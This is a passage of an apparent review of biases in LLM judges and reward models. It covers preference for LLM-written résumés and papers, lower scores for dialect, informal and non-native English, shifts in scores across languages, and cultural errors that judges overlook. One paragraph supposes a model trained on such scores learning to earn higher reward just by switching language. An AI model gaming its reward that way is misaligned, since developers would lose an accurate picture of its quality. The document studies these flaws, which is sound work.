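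To estimate the effect on hiring, the researchers simulated 30 rounds of shortlisting for each of 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates entered twice, once with their own summary and once with a summary written by the judge, and the judge chose four of the ten entries. On average across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, entries with the judge's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in fields such as agriculture. If the 60% is a ratio, the judge's summaries filled about 2.5 of the four places instead of 2. But the paper also uses "more likely" for differences in probability, and if that is the meaning here, the effect is larger.

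The simulation leaves out applicants who used a different LLM from the employer's. It therefore measures the advantage of using an LLM over writing unaided, but provides little evidence of the advantage of using the employer's own LLM over another.

Instructing the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, and to consider only the quality of the content, reduced the bias. So did a majority vote among the judge and two very small models, Llama 3.2-1B and 3B.

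| Judge | No remedy | Instruction | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote's apparent advantage over the other remedy may not mean much. The small models had little or no preference between their own summaries and human ones, but choosing at random would give the same result. Adding two models that chose at random would alone cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 41%, because they would outvote it in a quarter of cases. Nobody checked whether the panel chose better candidates.

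### Products, abstracts and films

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) compared LLM judges with people on the same choices. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films, and had five models, from GPT-3.5 to Llama-3.1-70B, write their own versions. Each model then acted as a shopping or research assistant and recommended one option from each pair, which consisted of a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. The judge saw each pair in both orders.

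To guard against missing facts, GPT-4 first extracted a product's features from the human advertisement, and the models wrote from that list. For papers they worked from the full text without its abstract, but for films they had only the title and year. Human research assistants made the same choices without knowing who had written what. The table gives how often each group chose the LLM-written description:

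| Item | Author | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People also liked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so the LLM judges' preference for them may partly reflect better writing. Taste differed most clearly on product descriptions, where people mostly chose the human version and the models mostly didn't. The human figures are rough because only 13 human assistants took part, about six for each kind of item, and they were not real customers.

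Some judges also strongly tended to choose whichever item came first. Llama-3.1-70B did so for 73% of the products. Because each pair appeared in both orders, this tendency moves the figures towards 50% and would hide a preference for LLM text rather than create one.

The experiment also includes the comparison that is missing for résumés, since every model judged every other model's text against human text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used 21,828 of these choices to look for an extra preference for the judge's own writing. In this analysis, the share of choices in which judge j picks author i's text over the human text is

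y(i, j) = m + a(i) + b(j) + c × [i = j]

where m is the overall average, a(i) is the general appeal of the author's text, b(j) is the judge's general liking for LLM text, and c counts only when the judge wrote the text itself. With five models in both roles, c equals the average of the five own-text shares minus the average of the other twenty.

For products these averages were 78.8% and 77.5%, so judges favoured their own writing by 1.3 points. The difference was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 for films. Over all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To see whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin reassigned the "own" judge of each author in all 120 possible ways, and 14% of these assignments gave a difference at least as high. The test would probably have detected a bias of 3.4 points or more, but could have missed a smaller one.

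The shared preference is much larger. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. This is worse for someone who writes without an LLM than if each model favoured only its own output, because in that case changing the judge would remove the disadvantage. With a shared preference, that person could be rejected repeatedly, even by employers who use different models.

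### Research papers written by a model

*LLM-REVAL* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whole papers. The researchers chose 100 real submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write a competing paper for each from the same keywords. The models predicted their results instead of running experiments, and the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the one in the matching human paper. In the 2026 version of the study, three newer models reviewed both sets of papers, and a paper needed an average score of 6 out of 10 to be accepted.

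| Reviewer | Score, human papers | Score, LLM papers | Accepted, human papers | Accepted, LLM papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The differences in score were small, but they had a large effect on acceptance because most averages were probably close to 6. GPT-5.5 had the largest difference in score even though DeepSeek models wrote the papers, which again suggests a shared taste.

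The evidence that the higher scores were wrong is weaker. Thirteen annotators with graduate-level training in computer science compared 15 pairs of papers, with two verdicts on each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 verdicts (56.7%) and the LLM paper in 10 (33.3%), and called the other three ties. However, Li and colleagues had picked the 15 pairs in which the LLM paper's lead in score was largest. A reviewer model is most likely to have overrated the LLM paper in those pairs, so the result doesn't carry over to the other 85. With so few verdicts, a split of 17 to 10 or wider would occur about a quarter of the time even if the annotators had no preference.

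Another test used only the human papers, which left less room for differences in substance to affect the scores. An LLM rewrote parts of them while keeping the results and other content. After it had polished 40% of the text, the papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. The change in wording alone therefore raised scores, though some of the increase could be a fair reward for clarity.

The reviewer models also marked down papers whose main contribution was to expose failures or risks, such as audits for bias. Li and colleagues matched each of these with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same score from human reviewers. All three models scored the papers on failures and risks lower, by 0.31 to 0.48 points. Revision did not help much. After five rounds of changes based on the models' own reviews, GPT-5.5's average score for a group of such papers had fallen from 5.00 to 4.75.

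### Reviews at real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same preference in over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They counted a text as LLM-assisted if its word frequencies suggested that an LLM had produced more than 15% of it. At the latest ICLR in the data, about 3% of papers and 27% of reviews met this test. The average ratings at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

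| Paper | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores to both groups of papers, but the increase was apparently much larger for LLM-assisted papers. After adjusting for research area, the difference between the two increases was 0.376 points, far more than chance would explain.

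These averages compare different papers, and those that received LLM-assisted reviews may have been better or worse than the rest. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared reviews of the same paper, using 10,945 papers that had received both kinds. The LLM-assisted review was higher by 0.340 points if the paper was LLM-assisted and by 0.244 if it was not. The extra leniency toward LLM-assisted papers was thus 0.096 points, which was smaller than in the averages and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058).

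Paper quality can explain the rest. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the others. For papers with a quality score of 3 or less, LLM-assisted reviews gave scores about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, whether or not the paper was LLM-assisted. For good papers the difference disappeared. LLM-assisted papers were more often weak, so they benefited from this leniency more often.

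Of the papers sorted by quality, about 52% of the LLM-assisted ones were in the lowest group, compared with about 28% of the others. A bonus of 0.45 points for every paper in that group would raise the average score of the LLM-assisted papers by 0.23 and that of the others by 0.12. The difference of 0.11 is about as large as the extra leniency that remained, and it could arise without any favouritism towards LLM text.

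Comparing reviews of the same paper showed no significant extra kindness toward LLM-assisted papers in any of the four quality groups. Each group had between 29 and 173 such papers, too few to rule out a small effect. A regression that compared different papers found extra kindness of about 0.5 points for papers of middling quality, but the same-paper estimates for the two middle groups were 0.08 and −0.09.

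The leniency is more extreme in reviews that an LLM writes alone. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of the papers, and it gave almost all of them a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. At ICLR, its scores were higher than the human reviewers' by 2.25 points for LLM-assisted papers and 1.62 points for the others. A reviewer that gives every paper nearly the same score will exceed human scores most for the group that humans rate lowest, which could explain the 0.63-point gap without favouritism. Among accepted papers, where the two groups were of similar quality, the gap was −0.04 points.

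Some newer models use a narrow range of ratings as well. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings of 50 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave an average of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8, and Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both gave 7.9. Human reviewers rated the accepted papers 1.53 points higher than the rejected ones. The gap was 0.87 for GPT-5, 0.09 for Qwen and −0.03 for Llama, so the last two models' ratings barely differed between accepted and rejected papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that three LLMs also used a narrower part of the scale than people did on 300 submissions. Human reviewers gave higher scores to papers chosen for a talk than to those chosen for a poster, but none of the three LLMs did.

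### Why the experiments and the conference data differ

The experiments on résumés and products force a choice between two texts. A judge that slightly but consistently prefers one kind of writing will pick it every time, which makes a small preference look enormous. Conference reviewers score each paper separately, and the same preference might be worth only a fraction of a point. In the polishing test in *LLM-REVAL*, the effect was a quarter of a point, which is small compared with the standard deviation of human ratings at ICLR, about 1.7 points.

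Wording also makes up much more of what the judge can assess in the experiments. The résumé judges saw only a few lines about each applicant, and the two versions described the same person. A research paper has methods and results that matter far more than its style. At real conferences, people who use LLMs may also differ from those who don't, and the LLM users' papers were weaker on average. The conference data therefore need a correction for quality, which an experiment with matched texts can largely avoid.

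The conference data are also weaker evidence of what an LLM prefers, because a person is responsible for each rating. A reviewer may decide on a score and only then have an LLM improve the prose. The final recommendations suggest that people don't simply copy the model's verdict. Sharma and colleagues found that senior reviewers whose summaries were LLM-assisted accepted more papers than others did at the same scores. But when GPT-4o decided on 230 papers by itself, it accepted only 19%, while the conference had accepted 47%.

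Finally, the word-frequency test can't identify which model an author or reviewer used, and it misses light editing. Some papers and reviews in the "human" groups will therefore have had help from an LLM, which makes the groups more alike and any preference harder to detect. The conference data are good evidence against a large bias in peer review where people make the decisions, but weak evidence about automated hiring, where a model may choose from short summaries before anyone has read an application.

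## How dialect, second-language writing and choice of language change scores

The preference for LLM-written text is one case of a judge reacting to wording. Wording also depends on a writer's dialect and first language, which stay the same from one exam or application to the next. If a widely used judge marks writers down for either, they lose points everywhere it is used. Experiments have found large deductions for informal and non-native English in essays. For dialect, the results depend on who wrote the test sentences. Some judges also score text in certain languages too generously.

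### Keeping the content the same

Researchers separate form from content by giving a judge two texts that make the same points in different forms and comparing the scores. This matched-text design comes from sociolinguistics, where listeners rate the speakers in recordings of different dialects or languages. If the content is the same, a consistent difference in score must come from the form.

Comparing a judge's scores for two versions of the same text depends on the quality of the translation. A translation can lose a qualification, add an error or read like something nobody would write, and the judge may then be reacting to those flaws rather than to the dialect or language. This is a particular risk when a program translates mainstream English into a dialect.

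Even with a perfect match, a difference in score is a bias only when it goes beyond what the marking criteria call for. A test of English should give fewer points for faulty English, while a maths exam should do so only if the wording obscures the reasoning.

### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, a test set that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer. They used a program to translate all the texts into the dialect, with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

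All 17 models picked the better answer less often after translation into dialect. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the fall was statistically significant for 12 of them. One model preferred a refusal when a question about a PIN was in its original wording, but preferred an answer that gave out a number when the question was in dialect.

The translations may explain some of this. In an earlier check of the pronunciation rules on social media posts, linguistics students who spoke the dialect rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. One translated answer in the reward-model test contains the spelling "uploat".

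The models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals, with average differences of 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But on 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine the dialect version. In most of these pairs, the dialect text was an original tweet and the mainstream text was its translation, so a general tendency to score translated text lower could explain both results. The human-written pairs are also an imperfect test, because reward models normally score answers to prompts and the tweets had none. It remains unclear how much accuracy the models lose on text that speakers of the dialect write themselves.

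Poor comprehension may also distort scores. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found that language models answer multiple-choice questions less accurately in non-standard dialects of English. A judge that misunderstands a question is likely to misjudge the answers, even if it is not biased against the dialect.

When the prompt was in dialect, all 17 reward models still scored a mainstream answer above a dialect one. Training with them would push a chatbot towards mainstream English whichever dialect the user writes in. This is less clearly a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that didn't.

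### Rating two dialects side by side

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) avoided machine translation in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American Language, each paired with a mainstream version written by a person. These tweets also make up most of the human-written pairs in the reward-model study. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model rated the texts from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and articulateness. Each model rated the two versions in separate prompts, then together in one prompt.

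When the models rated each version in a separate prompt, they gave the dialect versions lower scores on good traits and higher scores on bad ones. The effect size was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness, depending on the model, and below 0.2 for determination. When both versions appeared in the same prompt, the differences grew for most traits, and DeepSeek's effect sizes rose by 52% on average. Other versions of Llama also tended to rate the dialect versions worse, but the differences did not consistently grow when both versions appeared together.

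Unlike the judges in the résumé experiments, these models didn't have to pick a winner, so a forced choice can't explain the increase. Kondapally and colleagues suggest that direct comparison makes small differences stand out more. If so, an audit that shows the judge one text at a time could underestimate the bias of a system that ranks candidates against each other. Naming the dialects in the prompt made the side-by-side differences even larger for DeepSeek and the OpenAI model.

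However, these are ratings of traits such as sophistication, which depends partly on how formal the language is. They don't measure how much a judge would deduct from a good answer for being in dialect.

### Informal and non-native English in student work

An experiment on grading comes closer to that question. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer with grammar and spelling errors, in informal language and in non-native phrasing, which gave 180 altered responses. One informal maths answer ends "boom x = 4", and its non-native counterpart says "2x is becoming 8". Two models graded the originals and the altered versions on a scale from 1 to 10. The prompt told them to judge correctness only and not to penalise grammar, style or informal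 language. The average deductions for essays were:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six deductions were statistically significant. Llama's deduction for informal language was very consistent (effect size 4.25), so nearly every essay must have lost about two points.

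In programming there was no significant deduction, and in maths the only one was Qwen's 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. Jadhav and colleagues think style matters less when a model can check whether an answer is right. But both models gave nearly full marks to most of the maths answers, and all the answers were good to begin with, so the experiment can't show whether style affects partial credit for a flawed solution.

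The essay results have a different weakness. The researchers wrote the essays and set the reference scores themselves, and some of the informal versions may have argued their point less clearly, since an argument depends on its exact wording more than an equation does. Under a rubric that rewards academic style, part of the deduction would be fair. But the instructions here told the model to ignore style, so a teacher who relied on them would still be giving students lower marks for it.

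### First language and TOEFL scores

Examiners grade command of the language as part of TOEFL, an English test that many universities use for admission. For *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 27B on 480 essays with human scores. The model then scored 12,100 other TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 first languages on a scale from 0 to 5. The public data for these essays include only the low, medium or high band that human raters gave them.

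Within each band assigned by human raters, the model gave higher scores to essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to essays by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The European group's lead was 0.33 points among medium-band essays, 0.30 among high-band essays and 0.21 among low-band ones. The model moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's.

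These are real essays without matched versions, so the gap could reflect quality. The medium band runs from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group that writes better overall will tend to score nearer the top of it. Human raters placed 43% of the European group's essays in the high band and 22% of the East Asian group's. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, this difference explains only about 0.1 of the 0.33-point gap in the medium band and almost none of the gap in the low band. Rating errors could explain more, because when two essays have the same human rating, the essay from the stronger group is more likely to deserve a higher rating.

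The model may also react more strongly than the rubric intends to habits that writers carry over from their first language, such as ways of organising an argument. Gayed could not separate these explanations without the exact human scores. The mix of first languages in the training essays doesn't seem to be the cause. Korean speakers had written 56 of those essays and Spanish speakers 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it.

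### Hedged and confident research papers

Writers also differ in how cautiously they phrase claims. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected. It wrote four versions of each paper: one confident, one hedged, one with features typical of native writers and one with features typical of non-native writers. Six models then reviewed every version separately.

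All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the hedged one, by ratios ranging from 1.3:1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7:1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5 out of 10, Claude accepted only the confident version of 21.0% of the papers and only the hedged version of 2.8%. Chance accounts for some of these differences. Claude also accepted only one of the native and non-native versions for 16% of papers, but it favored each version about equally often.

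Hedging seems to lower the models' scores more than confidence raises them. All six models scored the hedged versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The hedged versions also differed more from the originals in how much they hedged, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions.

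Hedging can change what a paper claims, too. In one of the published examples, the confident version describes a method as "preserving" a paper's content, while the hedged version says it is only "seeking to preserve" it. A reviewer could fairly consider this a weaker claim. The rewriting instructions prohibited changes to the evidence or scientific meaning, but the hedged versions scored 0.895 out of 1 on an automatic check of factual consistency, the lowest of the four. The result probably reflects both a reasonable response to weaker claims and a penalty for cautious prose.

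None of the six reviewer models significantly preferred native to non-native style. This is consistent with the grading experiment, because the non-native versions were grammatical, publishable English with a narrower vocabulary. The models could evidently tell the styles apart, since GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one when the researchers added an instruction to give substantial weight to linguistic style.

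Human reviewers are not a neutral standard for judging second-language writing. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from an experiment in which people rated the same scientific content lower when its English seemed non-native.

### The same answer in 25 languages

A change of language leaves even less of the form intact. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had five models judge parallel answers in five tasks, covering 25 languages in all. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for agreement among several raters, and treated each language as a rater. If A is the share of verdict pairs that agree and E is the share that would agree by chance, then

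κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, although the mean over all their judges and tasks is 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, which its developers trained specifically for multilingual use.

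A low kappa can be misleading, however. Every answer in the study was a known correct one, so a good judge should accept nearly all of them. Two verdicts will then usually agree by chance, which leaves little room for kappa to rise. The agreement figures below follow from the accuracy and kappa that Fu and Liu report:

| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Agreement by chance | Actual agreement | Kappa |
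|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, reading questions | 97.7% | 95.4% | 96.1% | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.3, maths | 64.3% | 54.1% | 58.6% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 54.9% | 79.3% | 0.54 |

GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages 96% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.14. Llama's kappa was similar, but its verdicts did change with the language. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had the same problem when scoring reference answers, and they attribute the near-zero kappas to the statistic. An average kappa of 0.3 therefore doesn't mean that judges usually contradict themselves across languages. The low acceptance rates for some tasks are more worrying, because the answers were correct.

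### Why generous scores do harm

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) used both good and bad answers from RewardBench, which professional translators had translated into 22 other languages. Four LLM judges and four reward models scored them. The LLM judges' average scores for the same content differed across languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web generally received higher scores, and this relationship was strong among reward models (rank correlation of −0.81). For two further judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, the difference across languages was between 0.55 and 1.28 points.

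These judges mostly score chatbots' answers, so extra points for those languages can harm the speakers who read the answers. A developer who sees higher scores for Hindi than for English may conclude that the chatbot works well in Hindi and leave its faults uncorrected. A safety filter with the same bias lets through harmful answers that it would block in English. If developers use the scores for training, a model might also learn to earn a higher reward just by switching language.

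The usual check doesn't reveal the problem. Developers often validate a judge by its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher. Suppose a judge adds c points to everything in one language. The difference between answers a and b in that language is then

(r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b)

When a judge compares two answers in the same language, any bonus c it gives that language cancels out, so c does not affect which answer wins. The Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models also depends only on the difference between the two scores. If both answers in every training pair are in the same language, training does not correct c.

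A fixed cut-off exposes differences in scores between languages. On safety prompts, one reward model based on Llama had a pairwise accuracy of 93% in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same cut-off for both languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One prompt was a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, and the worse answer accepted that premise. The model ranked this answer below the better one in both languages, but scored it −4.51 in English, which failed the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, which passed.

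Correcting the scores with a separate offset for each language reduced such gaps in acceptance by 61% on average. This requires software to identify the language, and the software can misidentify mixed text. When the researchers put Hindi content in an English frame, the software identified 44% of the prompts as English, and the acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues expected uncertainty to be the reason, and languages in which a model was less certain did get higher scores. This seems to conflict with the familiarity explanation of self-preference, in which judges favour predictable text. But within a single language, less predictable answers did not consistently score higher, and in chat tasks they mostly scored lower, so uncertainty about a particular answer can't be the whole explanation.

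Other judges and languages give different results. Mehrabi and colleagues had four models score mostly human-written reference answers in 27 languages. With a simple prompt, English scored 0.25 points higher than low-resource languages on question answering and 0.35 points lower on maths. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, English scored 0.54 points higher on maths, though each maths set had only eight problems per language. The low-resource languages in this study are African ones such as Yoruba and Wolof, which have far less text for models to learn from than Hindi or Hebrew. There is good evidence that scores can shift with language, but anyone using a judge has to measure the direction for their own languages and prompt.

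### When the judge compares two languages

Judges tend to favour English when they directly compare answers in different languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 11,478 exam questions that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Seven judges chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and one in another language, with instructions to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, which means they leaned towards English answers.

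When the question was in the other language, Aya Expanse still favoured English in almost every case, while M-Prometheus, a model built for multilingual judging, almost always favoured the language of the question. Favouring the question's language could be sensible in a chatbot, because someone who asks in Swahili may not read English, but the instructions here excluded it.

A judge could in principle give Hindi answers generous scores one at a time and still choose English answers in a direct comparison. But the two studies used different judges and material, so their results may differ not only because of the method of judging. Predictability explained only part of the preference in the direct comparisons, and the unexplained part was largest for low-resource languages such as Yoruba.

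Zhou, Luo and colleagues also tested pairs in which both answers were in the same language, so that neither answer could gain an advantage from its language. Judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba, where some did little better than guessing. The gap between English and other languages was smallest in maths and engineering and larger in subjects such as psychology and business, possibly because questions in those subjects depend more on cultural context.

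## What judges miss in culturally specific text

Readers who grew up in Jakarta may find a passage in a story set there wrong even though every fact in it is correct. The story has no single right answer to judge it against, whereas an exam question can have one even when it depends on cultural context. Several recent studies compare LLM judges with readers from the culture concerned. The judges overlooked much of what the readers noticed, and for some communities the judges' scores had little relation to the readers' scores. The judges did much better when the prompt stated the cultural norm they had to apply.

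### Thin and thick errors

A thin error breaks a rule of the language or gets a fact wrong, so anyone can confirm it with a dictionary or encyclopaedia. A thick error concerns what something suggests to local readers, whether it fits its setting, or what the text leaves out. The terms come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularised them. Geertz called an account of behaviour "thick" if it included what the behaviour meant to the people involved.

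*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether LLM judges can find both kinds, includes an example from a story set in Indonesia. The story calls the scent of jasmine a harbinger of peace, which a fact-checker would have no reason to correct. But Indonesians use jasmine in funeral rites, and to many readers, especially Javanese ones, a sudden strong scent of it suggests death and the presence of spirits.

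The researchers tried fact-checking anyway, having a model extract the cultural claims from each text and compare them with Google search results. In 2,122 sentences, the search results supported the claim even though native speakers had confirmed an error in the same passage. One text correctly described *han* as a Korean concept of collective grief but used it to explain funeral customs, which makes a broad historical feeling sound like mourning for the dead.

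The benchmark contains 1,050 responses to everyday requests for stories, ideas and advice. Three models wrote them about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and in the local language. The researchers recruited 44 native speakers and had two of them mark the errors in each response. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 also marked errors. The two people then reviewed each other's marks and the models' marks. The final set contains the 7,470 errors that every human reviewer accepted.

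Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.1% of Gemini's and 24.0% of GPT-5.1's. Gemini's lower share doesn't necessarily mean that it found fewer thick errors than people did, because before the review it had marked an average of 4.9 errors per response, compared with 2.3 for the human annotators. Recall, the share of known errors that a judge finds, is a better test.

### How many errors judges find

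Ten models, most of them newer than the two annotators, searched the responses for errors. A judge's mark counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with a known error: the words in both passages had to make up more than a fifth of the words in either. Precision is the share of a judge's marks that are correct in this sense. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

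F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, so a judge can't score well by marking everything or by marking only the most obvious mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest F1, at 0.51, with a precision of 0.46 and a recall of 0.55. Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher precision, at 0.55, but a recall of only 0.36, for an F1 of 0.44.

The six best judges found thin errors more often than most thick ones:

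| Kind of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Language mistake (thin) | Using the Indonesian word for soybeans to mean soy milk | 36–72% |
| Wrong fact (thin) | A degree course that the named university doesn't offer | 38–69% |
| Wrong scope (thick) | Treating religious activities in general as Islamic study | 28–47% |
| Wrong connotation (thick) | Jasmine as a sign of peace | 25–55% |
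| Missing context (thick) | A list of Indonesia's minority religions without Catholicism and Confucianism | 19–31% |

The line between thin and thick is not sharp. Anyone can look up which religions Indonesia officially recognises, so the last example is thick only because the error is an omission. Omissions may be hard for judges mainly because there is no passage in the text to mark as wrong. A model sorted most of the errors into categories, and its agreement with human sorting was moderate (kappa 0.56), about the same as agreement between two people (0.59).

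### How reliable the list of errors is

The final set probably overstates how well the judges perform. Reviewers confirmed 84% to 93% of the models' marks, depending on the model, country and language, but only 64% to 87% of each other's. Models mark more thin errors, which are easier to confirm, and a fluent explanation may also have persuaded some reviewers. Either way, the set contains many errors that models are good at finding. The two highest scorers, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, are successors of models that helped build the set.

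The researchers therefore also scored the judges on only the errors that humans had found. No judge caught more than 48% of these, and the best F1 fell to 0.26. F1 fell partly because a judge that marks a real error found only by a model now gets no credit for it, which lowers its precision. The 48% is unaffected, because it measures only the share of human-found errors that a judge caught. But to tell how poor that result is, one would need to know how many of the errors found by one native speaker another would find independently. That share would be well below 100%, since the second annotator sometimes rejected an error even after seeing the explanation.

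The judges may be more precise than their scores suggest, because the set doesn't include every error in the responses and some marks counted as wrong may have been right. The annotators were also mostly young people from university circles, and 13 of the 14 from Bangladesh were men, so an older reader in a village might object to different passages.

Better instructions helped a little. The researchers gave Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, definitions and examples of each error category. Its recall rose from 34% to 39%, but its precision fell from 60% to 52%, so F1 barely changed (0.43 to 0.44). Recall improved by 6.8 points for thick errors and 4.5 for thin ones. With examples of thin errors only, the model found fewer errors in four of the five thick categories, so examples seem to direct a judge's attention as well as inform it. Similar guidance raised the recall of two Gemini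 models by about 5 points but slightly lowered their F1.

Choosing a regional model didn't help either. On Korean responses, the Korean model EXAONE 4.5 had an F1 of 0.24, half that of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Two groups of raters with opposite tastes

For each country, *JuICE* uses reviewers from that country and keeps only the errors they agree on. But many judges serve users in several countries, and those users may have different standards. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this case with VOIR DIRE, a benchmark of 626 AI-generated images of food, clothing and buildings, half with American content and half with Chinese. Each image comes with an evaluative question answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, for instance, while in mainland China it has a reputation for being fresh and reliable.

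Five American and five Chinese raters answered every question. Raters within each group agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese. However, the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12, and their ratings of an image differed by 1.77 points on average. Both groups agreed on which culture each image showed, so the raters had not misunderstood the images.

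The disagreement is partly a result of the design. Lee and colleagues wrote questions on which the two cultures could plausibly differ and discarded pairs where there was no reason to expect a difference. The figure of −0.12 therefore doesn't show how often Americans and Chinese people disagree in general. The sample was also very small, and all ten raters were between 24 and 30 and familiar with both cultures. A high alpha within a group shows that its five raters shared a standard, but not that people in their country generally share it.

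Still, such questions exist, and no judge can match both groups on them. If the two groups' ratings have a correlation of ρ, and a judge's ratings have a correlation of a with the first group's, then their correlation b with the second group's has an upper limit:

b ≤ aρ + √((1 − a²)(1 − ρ²))

With ρ = −0.12, a judge that correlates at 0.9 with the American raters can correlate at most at 0.32 with the Chinese ones. The highest correlation a judge can have with both groups equally is 0.66. A developer who checked the judge only against Americans could truthfully report excellent agreement with humans, while Chinese users would still get poor verdicts. Pooling all ten raters would also hide the problem, because even a judge that perfectly matched the pooled average would correlate at only about 0.66 with either group.

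"Agreement with humans" therefore means agreement with a particular reference pool. This matters more for taste and manners than for arithmetic, where any competent pool gives the same answers. Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group separately.

### Few low scores, and a lean to one side

Six models that can read images, three American and three Chinese, also rated the set. Lee and colleagues identify two failures, one of which is that the models seldom gave low scores. Depending on the model, only 6% to 16% of ratings were a 1 or a 2. The American raters' consensus was 2 or lower for 213 images, but the models rated those images that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

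The other failure is a lean towards one group's norm, in this case the Chinese raters'. The models' ratings differed from the American consensus by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese consensus by 1.03. The whole lean came from the Chinese images:

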